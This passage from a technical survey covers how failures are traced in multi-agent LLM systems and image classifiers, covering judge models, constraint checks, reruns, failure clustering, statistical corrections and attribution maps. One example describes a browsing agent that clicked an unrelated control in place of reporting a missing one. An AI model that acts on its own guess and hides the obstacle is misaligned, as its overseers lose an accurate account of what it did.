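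The simplest method is to give a language model the transcript and ask which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in three ways. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly asked it which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log, with about 54% accuracy on the Magentic-One runs. It was best at naming the step when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy there was at most 8.8%.

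Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy of 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the automatically assembled systems and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Magentic-One runs. All the paper's Magentic-One scores are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 found the failing step in just one more run than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each did.

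Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the others. In one of the uncertain runs, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. One could reasonably blame either agent. Many of the uncertain runs also contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes.

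Judges also tend to pick steps that come too late. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. For example, a wrong click looks harmless, while the failed attempts to recover from it fill the log with errors. The paper's method, SOAP, runs the transcript through a language model and scores how unusual the model's internal representation of each step is. It then raises a step's score if later steps that drew heavily on it also look unusual. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP reached a step accuracy of 47.6% on the automatically assembled systems and 34.5% on Magentic-One, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompting method with the same model.

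### Checking each step against constraints

Giving a judge evidence that a program has already checked can also help it. AgentRx uses a language model to write constraints that the run should satisfy. Some come from the tool descriptions and task rules and apply to the whole run, while others come from what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass.

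In one run, an agent in an online shop looked up a product and told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the count with the agent's claim. The numbers didn't match, so AgentRx logged the violation with the evidence. A judge model then read the transcript and the log, and chose the failing step and a failure category. It could overrule any violation it judged irrelevant.

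Barke and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 39 failed runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop. The judge's step accuracy was 29.9% without the constraints and 42.7% with them. The improvement on Magentic-One was smaller, from 32.6% to 36.4%. The paper's headline figure of 75% is the average relative improvement over an adapted Who&When prompt, a weaker baseline than the paper's own judge. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

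Constraints can only reveal problems that a person or model wrote them to detect. A third of the τ-bench failures came from requests that lacked necessary information, but in a breakdown by category, the judge never identified this cause, with or without the constraints. A real violation can also be a late symptom of an earlier error. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded, but AgentRx directed the judge to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the system.

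*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, which tries to correct for this in workflows that people assemble from ready-made blocks. It gives a block a higher suspicion score the more constraints the block violates and the earlier it comes, since an earlier error can affect more of the workflow.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

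FAMAS, a method by Ge and colleagues, borrows a technique from conventional debugging, in which a line of code is suspicious if failing tests execute it and passing tests don't. FAMAS reruns the failed task 20 times from the beginning. A language model reduces each log to a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then counts how often each action appears in failed and successful runs.

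Its basic score for an action is:

S = ½ [F / (all failed runs) + F / (F + P)]

Here F is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and P is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose 12 runs fail and 9 succeed, counting the original. A bad search that appears in 10 failed runs and one successful run scores ½ (10/12 + 10/11), or about 0.87. A planning step that appears in all 21 runs scores ½ (12/12 + 12/21), or about 0.79. The full method adjusts these scores for repeated actions and for how active each agent is.

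With Qwen2.5-72B processing the logs, FAMAS identified the labelled agent in 57.6% of the Who&When runs and the labelled action in 29.4%. The basic formula alone found the action in 21.2%. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs.

The comparison works best when the same mistake recurs and some runs avoid it. If every rerun fails, F / (F + P) is 1 for every action that appears, so FAMAS can rank actions by little except how common each one is. A one-off mistake may never recur in the reruns. The scores are also correlations, so an error message that appears only in failed runs can score as high as the search that led to it.

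### Editing a step and rerunning

DoVer tests a suspected cause of failure by changing it. It divides the transcript into attempts, starting a new one whenever the system makes a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and writes an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator gave another agent. DoVer then restores the system to that point, inserts the edit and lets the run continue. It does this three times and counts the suspected cause as validated if at least two reruns succeed.

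On failed tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the edited reruns succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested 171 hypotheses on these tasks and classed about 16% as validated and 18% as refuted. Another 61% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one refuted case, the edit told the browsing agent to open a file it had already opened. In an inconclusive case, the edit told it to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool to do this. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, the agents could use DoVer's edits to solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

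With only three reruns, even three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 63%. The main results also lack a control in which the system continues from the same point without an edit. If unedited reruns succeeded 30% of the time, an edit that did nothing would count as validated about 22% of the time. This matters most for DoVer's best result, a 49% success rate on maths problems, because the original system had solved 91% of the full set and some of its failures may have been due to chance.

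A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original step was wrong. The new instruction may contain a useful hint, and several different edits can each make the same run succeed. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a working system, but it makes edits a poor way to identify which step caused the failure.

### How accurate the methods are now

The table gives top step accuracies from these studies on several sets of failed runs. The test sets and conditions differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

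| Failed runs | Method and model | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (deliberately inserted errors) | RecordRoute, a trained ranker using word and character frequencies | 90.9% |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | AgentRx, GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled systems | Judge, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| τ-bench, shop tasks | AgentRx, GPT-5 | 42.7% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | FAMAS, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.4% |
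| Who&When, Magentic-One | Judge, Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, with correct answers supplied | Debugging agent that can rerun steps | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, without correct answers | Debugging agent that can rerun steps | 27.6% |
| TraceElephant, without correct answers | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

AgentRx contributes little to the high score on Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services. Flash's runs have a median of only three steps, and Barke and colleagues found that the judge alone reached 80.2%.

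FAMAS has a slight advantage in this comparison because it identifies a type of action, which may occur at several steps, as the search for the fish-bag paper did.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the 90.9% figure. Its method learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of words distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. The method is very accurate on Who&When Pro, a set of 6,257 failures that researchers created by inserting errors, but less than a third as accurate on TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally.

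Inserted errors seem easier to find for reasons that have little to do with diagnosis. Always choosing the last step is right for 49.4% of the runs in Who&When Pro, but for only 2.3% of those in TraceElephant. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when the researchers hid the task and masked the content words. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49.0%, slightly fewer than the last-step rule. An engineer with a new system should expect results closer to those on natural failures.

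### What the transcript leaves out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not the prompts and messages it received, so an agent that appears to ignore an instruction may never have seen it. Chen and colleagues estimate that these gaps prevent a developer from reliably identifying the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When runs.

TraceElephant was built to measure how much records beyond the agents' outputs help in finding the failing step. It contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One and two other systems, with each agent's inputs, outputs and configuration, and the design of the system. Engineers can also rerun the systems. A debugging agent that searched the full records identified the failing step 30% of the time and the responsible agent 66% of the time. With outputs alone, the figures were 17% and 54%.

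The agents' inputs mattered most. Removing them alone cut step accuracy to 19%, while removing only the information about configuration and design cut it to 23%. Letting the debugging agent rerun steps to check suspected errors raised step accuracy only three points above the result with full records. For a team that stores only its agents' replies, storing the inputs too is probably the easiest improvement.

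### What the judge model represents internally

A judge may name the wrong step even though its internal activations contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information in seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each transcript through a model and recorded its activations at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the labelled failing steps from the rest. For a new transcript, they predicted that the failing step was the one with the highest probe score.

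On the automatically assembled systems, the probes reached step accuracies of 37% to 48%, while the best prompt for each model reached 11% to 24%. On Magentic-One, the probes reached 18% to 29% and the prompts reached 4% to 18%. The researchers call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The experiment does not fully support that name. The probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, so part of the gap may come from training. A probe might also rely on cues such as a step's position or the presence of an error message. RecordRoute shows that a classifier can learn a lot from word frequencies alone, at least when the errors are artificial. The study does not compare its probes with a classifier given only such cues, or with probes on a randomised model.

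In an intervention, the researchers used labelled runs to find attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on, that tended to focus on the failing step. On new runs, they took a vote among these heads to choose a step, then altered other heads to push the model's answer towards it. For all seven models, this identified the failing step more accurately than the best prompt on both parts of Who&When. For the smallest, Qwen 0.5B, accuracy on the automatically assembled systems rose from 23.8% to 38.1%. The votes therefore contain useful information, but because the researchers steered the answer towards the chosen step, the experiment doesn't show that the model would normally use that information.

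### Tools for the people who debug agents

Most engineers will read an attribution in an interface, and few studies have measured whether such interfaces help. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested one such interface with ten software developers and ten people in other roles, such as product management and design. The tool uses a coding agent's transcript to produce a diagram of the agent's steps with the failure highlighted, a written account of the cause, and a list of suggested fixes. Each participant studied one failure with the raw transcript, one with a general chatbot of their choice, and one with the tool.

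| | Raw transcript | General chatbot | Joshi's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: accuracy in naming the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Others: accuracy in naming the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: minutes to understand the failure | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The chatbot condition is a useful baseline, because a developer without the tool would probably ask a chatbot. The chatbot alone accounted for about half of the developers' improvement over the raw transcript. But the study is small, and its failures were unusually simple. In 18 of the 32 it collected, the agent ran out of permitted attempts, and Joshi had set that limit as low as one in some runs. The paper is also inconsistent about planning failures, counting one among the 32 in one place and giving their share as 43.8% in another.

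XAgen (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) is designed for people who build agent systems but aren't AI specialists. Before designing it, the researchers interviewed 12 practitioners. One said they sometimes waited ten minutes just to check a fix, and another did not know how to divide credit among three agents. XAgen shows the run as a flowchart that lights up step by step. A judge model scores each task's output against its goal, and users can add comments that the judge takes into account later.

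Eight people used XAgen to improve two deliberately flawed systems, and rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool. They liked the flowchart best. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the right fault or how long they took, and did not test the judge's accuracy. Its accuracy is important because some participants copied the judge's explanations straight into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own".

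## Grouping failures that share a cause

Correcting a component or replaying a step can show where a failure arose. To repair the component, an engineer also needs to know which kinds of input it fails on, but a test usually produces only a list of failed inputs.

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 100 of 2,000 test images, and 40 of those 100 images show night scenes. This alone doesn't mean that the detector is worse at night. If 800 of the 2,000 images showed night scenes, 40 errors would be a rate of 5%, the same as for the whole test set. But suppose only 100 of them did:

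| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Day | 1,900 | 60 | 3.2% |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

If night made no difference, the 100 night images would contain about five errors, and the chance of 40 or more would be less than 1 in 10²⁴. Lowering the night error rate to the daytime rate would cut total errors from 100 to about 63.

"Night" still only describes when the detector fails. The cause might be low contrast, glare from headlights or a shortage of night images in the training data. The engineer could test whether low contrast is the cause by darkening daytime images and running the detector again. She also had to think of night as a possible group before she could count the failures in it, so researchers have developed methods that look for groups nobody has specified in advance.

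### Clustering failures by what the network used

An engineer could look for a common cause by reading attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image influenced the output. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that reading them one image at a time does not scale and risks confirmation bias. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method that compares such maps automatically. HUDD uses maps of the network's internal layers, which depend less on details such as the background.

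For each failed image, HUDD divides the score of the network's output among the neurons in the previous layer, in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer before that, and continues back through the network. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two earlier neurons contributed to it in the ratio 2 to 1, they receive 4 and 2. The result is a heatmap for each layer that lists the relevance of every neuron in it.

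HUDD rescales each layer's heatmaps to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two images a and b at that layer is then:

d(a,b) = √ Σᵢ (Hₐ,ᵢ − H_b,ᵢ)²

Here Hₐ,ᵢ is the relevance of neuron i for image a. Two images are close if the same neurons have similar relevance for both, even if the images look different to a person.

HUDD then clusters the failed images separately at each layer. Every image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. It settles on the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely tightens them. To choose among the layers, it computes a score for each:

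W = (1/k) Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) dⱼ

Here k is the number of clusters, nⱼ the number of images in cluster j, n the number of failed images and dⱼ the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j. HUDD keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest W. The weights nⱼ/n already sum to one, so also dividing by k favours layers with more clusters, even if those clusters are no tighter.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and identifies what they have in common. One of the networks in the study sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. In some of its clusters, the pupil was barely visible, and in others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. In another, the eyes were looking at the middle of the scene, for which the network had no label. More images with the existing labels could not fix that problem, because the direction was missing from the specification.

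Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four of them, for gaze, drowsiness, head pose and face landmarks, were part of driver-monitoring systems in development at the car supplier IEE and were trained on simulated images. The other two recognised traffic signs and eyeglasses in real photographs. HUDD found 14 to 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the face-landmark network, where the researchers ran it separately on seven parts of the face. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would inspect 1.5% to 23% of the images the network got wrong.

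The simulator's settings, such as the gaze angle, gave the researchers a way to check the clusters. They counted a cluster as explained if a setting they considered risky had at least 50% less variance in the cluster than among all failures, and its average was close to a risky value. By this standard, HUDD explained 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters. (Elsewhere the paper counts 16 gaze clusters.)

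The standard is lenient. For gaze angle, the risky values are the eight boundaries between directions, and an average counts as close if it is within a quarter of the distance between neighboring boundaries, so half of all angles qualify. However, some clusters that failed the check still pointed to a plausible cause. The faces in the two remaining head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and which no simulator setting recorded.

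### Choosing images for retraining

HUDD also uses the clusters to decide which new images are worth labelling. The engineer collects a large set of unlabelled images, and HUDD computes their heatmaps and measures how far each one is from the nearest failed image in every cluster. Each cluster has a quota:

Uⱼ = s × N × (1 − A) × nⱼ/n

N is the size of the test set, A is the network's accuracy on it, and s is a fraction that depends on the labelling budget. The researchers set s to 0.3. For the pedestrian detector, the quotas would total 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 30 images. A cluster with 40 of the 100 failures would get 12 of the 30 images.

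HUDD fills each cluster's quota with the closest images first and sends an image to its next-nearest cluster if the nearest is full. After people label the selected images, HUDD duplicates some at random until every cluster has the same number, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. It then retrains the network from its current weights on the original training data plus the new images.

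The table compares HUDD with the better of two baselines, in which the same number of images were picked at random for labelling. The retraining results are averages over ten runs.

| Network | Original accuracy | Best baseline | HUDD | HUDD's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 1.40 |
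| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 0.37 |

Most of the improvement came from having more labelled images. The landmark network gained 30.24 points with HUDD and 28.84 with randomly chosen images. HUDD's small advantage may be overstated, because HUDD chose images that resembled failures in the test set and the researchers measured accuracy on that same set.

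### Clustering by appearance

HUDD needs white-box access, which engineers may not have. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 ways of grouping failed images, most of which need only the images. To create failures with known causes, they took images that six networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed. For example, they blurred or darkened images and drew masks or sunglasses on faces.

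They measured purity, the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same cause, and coverage, the share of causes for which some cluster is at least 90% pure. In the method they recommend, VGG-16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, turns each image into a list of features. UMAP then compresses the lists while keeping similar images close together, and DBSCAN treats dense regions as clusters. The method's average purity was 94.3% and its coverage was 96.7%.

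Heatmaps generally produced less pure clusters. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps work poorly for causes that affect the whole image. For example, a network may fail on two faces because both are blurred, but if it relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other, their heatmaps differ.

However, the altered images may have favoured VGG-16, because every injected cause changed how an image looked. For failures that three of the networks already had, HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN produced the purest clusters, with 92% purity compared with 87% for the recommended method. But the recommended method covered all the known causes, while the heatmap combination covered 91% of them. The researchers did not include HUDD's original hierarchical clustering in the comparison because they had dropped it after a preliminary test.

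The recommended method also produced about six clusters per cause (174 clusters for 28 causes), so an engineer would have to notice which ones described the same problem. When the researchers varied how often each cause occurred, this method covered all of the common causes but only 85% of the less common ones. None of the methods did well on causes behind fewer than 5% of the failures.

### Writing the condition as a rule

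With HUDD, a person has to describe what the images in a cluster have in common. Pandora, which Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) describe in *Towards Accountable AI*, produces readable rules. They applied it to the image-captioning system whose components Nushi and colleagues had earlier corrected by hand, and reused the ratings and corrections for the same 1,000 images.

Pandora first clusters the images by the objects in them, so that kitchens and baseball games form separate groups. Within each group it fits a decision tree, a series of simple questions that together predict whether people will find the caption satisfactory. Some trees use the content of the image, such as whether it contains a person standing, to describe when the system fails, while others use information about the components, such as the detector's confidence, to describe how it fails. Both kinds of information can come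 from crowdworkers or from the system's own records.

Comparing crowdworkers' groupings with those based on the detector's words can reveal a fault in the detector. People were satisfied with 80% of the captions for images that crowdworkers had grouped as baseball, but with only 63% for images grouped using the detector's words. This suggests that the detector often detects baseball when there is none. It also detected a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one.

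In the detector's baseball group, captions were mostly wrong when the detector also reported a kite. In a decision tree for the whole dataset, captions were more likely to fail if the detector's confidence in their words was 0.92 or lower. These rules are correlations, but an engineer can test the first with a component fix that deletes "kite" from the detector's list.

Trees fitted to separate groups predicted satisfaction correctly for 75% to 79% of the images, while a single tree for all the images was correct for 60% to 71%. Always predicting a satisfactory caption would have been correct for 57.8%. Some of the improvement comes from differences in success rates between groups. In the surfing group, 90% of the captions were satisfactory and the trees were right 90% of the time, so they did no better than always predicting success. The groups were also small, with 1,000 images divided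 among 30 groups, or about 33 each, and a tree can easily fit a chance pattern in so few images.

### Searching for subgroups with high error

HUDD clusters only failures, so its clusters don't show whether the detector also succeeds on many images of the same kind. Slice discovery, the automatic search for error slices, usually covers successes as well. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs data the model did not train on, because a deep network may fit its training data almost perfectly.

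Early methods cluster first and name the clusters afterwards. Domino, for example, uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It groups images with similar content and similar errors, then retrieves phrases that lie close to each group in that space. *HiBug2* (2025) instead has a model tag images with attributes, then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates.

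Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the names for groups of errors usually come from a separate model with no connection to the failing model's reasoning. Their method takes the names from concepts the failing model uses. It works only on models built with a concept layer, whose units represent named concepts and from which the model computes its final decision. CB-SLICE changes each concept's value, finds which changes affect the decision most, and clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts.

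*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order by writing hypotheses first and then testing them. A language model proposes conditions in which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". Some conditions come from general knowledge and others from descriptions of objects in the test images. A second model scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the condition, and GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected the hypothesis about very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend.

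For their benchmark, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators found examples in a pool of about 12,000 images. Of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked as the best examples of each kind, 73% were correct on average, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also gave the engineer far less to read:

| | Groups reported | Groups related to a known failure | Known failures found |
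|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

These figures probably overstate how well both methods work. The researchers removed every error that did not belong to one of the defined kinds, whereas a real test set contains many isolated errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a group was related to a known failure, and it had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses.

The researchers also used one of the discovered groups, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to repair a detector. Giving such images more weight in training raised the detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. They did not compare this with giving extra weight to a random group, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on finding this particular group.

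### Do people draw the right conclusion?

A coherent group can still mislead the person viewing it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly for each group. Some groups came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of failures. The random groups served as a no-explanation baseline, showing how students did on the same debugging task without a grouping algorithm.

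The researchers then collected images that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
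| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

The students' hypotheses were no more reliable when they fitted the group well. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms search for images with errors. A group might contain 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza in which the model missed the broccoli, and leave out a hundred in which the model detected it.

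Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups made by algorithms, at least one student wrote a different hypothesis from the others. Some students asked to see more images to check their ideas. An interface could let them type a description and see the model's error rate on all the images that match it, including those the model got right.

### Patterns found by chance

The more subgroups an engineer searches, the more of them will look bad by luck. If she tests m independent subgroups that are all normal, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that this is over 64% for 20 subgroups and over 99% for 100.

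A high error rate in a small subgroup is especially likely to be due to chance. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on three of the ten test images that show a cyclist in the rain. That is six times its average error rate, and the chance of three or more errors in ten ordinary images is only about 1.2%. But in a search of 3,666 subgroups of ten images each, the number of subgroups HiBug2 reported, about 42 would look this bad on average even if the detector had no weakness in any of them.

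One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0014%. A looser approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported subgroups that are false alarms. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) recommends the strict approach when a false discovery would be intolerable, and says that exploratory work often uses the looser one. The night-time group, with 40 errors in 100 images, would easily meet either standard. The cyclists would fail the strict standard, and would meet the looser one only if more than 800 other subgroups looked at least as bad.

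Both corrections become awkward when an engineer keeps thinking of new subgroups, because the usual procedures require the number of tests in advance or become too strict as that number grows. Slice Finder, from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), therefore uses alpha-investing. This method starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. Slice Finder tests large subgroups with large effects first, since these are the most likely to be real.

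Any correction also makes it easier to miss a real weakness, as *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) points out. The detector may in fact fail on 30% of cyclists in the rain, but ten images are too few to tell. A hundred new images would probably be enough, because the expected number of errors is about 30 if the weakness is real and five if it isn't. This test would also need no correction for the search, because it would check a single hypothesis on images that played no part in suggesting it.

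### Failures that no group contains

No clustering method can find that the detector fails on wet roads in low sun if the test set contains no images of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for GH-ESD, whose language model may propose the right condition but would have no images to test it on.

Some newer methods look for failures beyond the existing data. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to generate questions about images for a second model, adapting them to the second model's answers until it finds questions that the second model answers wrongly. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model tests a smaller one and, after each round, groups the new failures into a catalogue of weaknesses with severity scores. These searches can reveal a weakness but not how often it will matter in use, because they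 deliberately target difficult cases.

Other failures are in the test set but are hard to describe. Attaoui and colleagues could link only 865 of the head-pose network's 1,580 original failures to a simulator setting they had identified as risky. They suggest that some of the rest came from combinations of lighting and head position that cast misleading shadows on the face. A method that searches named attributes will miss such a group unless someone has a name for it. HUDD might put the images in one cluster, and could then select similar ones for retraining without anyone naming the cause. But the engineer still could not say in which conditions the driver-monitoring system should not be trusted, which a safety analysis must establish.

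## Attribution maps and the shortcuts they miss

An engineer who knows that a detector fails on wet roads in low sun still has to find out what the detector responds to in those images. Engineers commonly use an attribution map for this, which interfaces usually display as a heatmap over the image. HUDD compares these maps automatically, but many engineers look at them one image at a time. For the braking car, the engineer would hope to see whether the "pedestrian" score came from a human outline or from the bright streak on the road.

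### How a map is computed

The simplest maps use the gradient. Let F(x) be the score that a network gives to one class, such as "pedestrian", for an image x. The map's value at pixel i is:

Mᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

A gradient attribution map shows how fast the model's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, that pixel's attribution is about 3. One backward pass through the network computes the attributions for every pixel, but it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

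A gradient can be zero at a pixel that strongly affects the score. Suppose the score depends only on one pixel's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score is twice the brightness up to a brightness of 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. At a brightness of 0.8, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. But blacking out the pixel would cut the score from 1 to 0.

A refinement called integrated gradients avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, and averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real image:

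Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first five eighths of the path and zero for the rest, so its average is 1.25. The pixel's attribution is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the whole score. But the term (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black object gets no attribution, however much the model relies on it.

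Two other methods appear in the experiments below. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive signals get through.

### Models with a planted shortcut

Engineers often use attribution maps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Ordinary testing can miss them. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, validation and test images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy stays high.

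Published explanations have sometimes revealed shortcuts, such as a network recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But an engineer who already suspects that the network relies on snow knows where to look. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations also help an engineer who has no such suspicion.

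They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a shortcut to the training images of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays). The shortcut was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated its spurious score:

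S = P(predicts pre-puberty with the tag | does not predict pre-puberty without it)

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

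They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" map in the table gives all the importance to the shortcut.

| Images | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
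|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with tag | Shortcut model and ideal (known shortcut) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands without tag | Shortcut model and normal model (unknown shortcut) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands with tag | Shortcut model and normal model (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands with tag | Normal model and ideal (false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
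| Hands with blur | Shortcut model and ideal (known shortcut) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dogs with tag | Shortcut model and ideal (known shortcut) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag | Normal model and ideal (false alarm) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When the tag was in the X-ray and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. They did much worse with the blur, which has no outline to highlight.

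The maps also gave false alarms, which are more troubling. They highlighted the tag even for the normal model, which ignored it. On the dog images, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). An engineer who saw a hospital tag highlighted could not conclude that the model was using it.

For unknown shortcuts, a high value means that the shortcut model's maps look normal, so nothing would alert the engineer. Most of the values for hands are low by the researchers' own scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. However, an engineer usually has only one model and cannot make this comparison. Two normal models trained from different starting points would also produce somewhat different maps, and a difference in the highlighted finger bones does not suggest a hospital tag.

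### When the shortcut is not in the image

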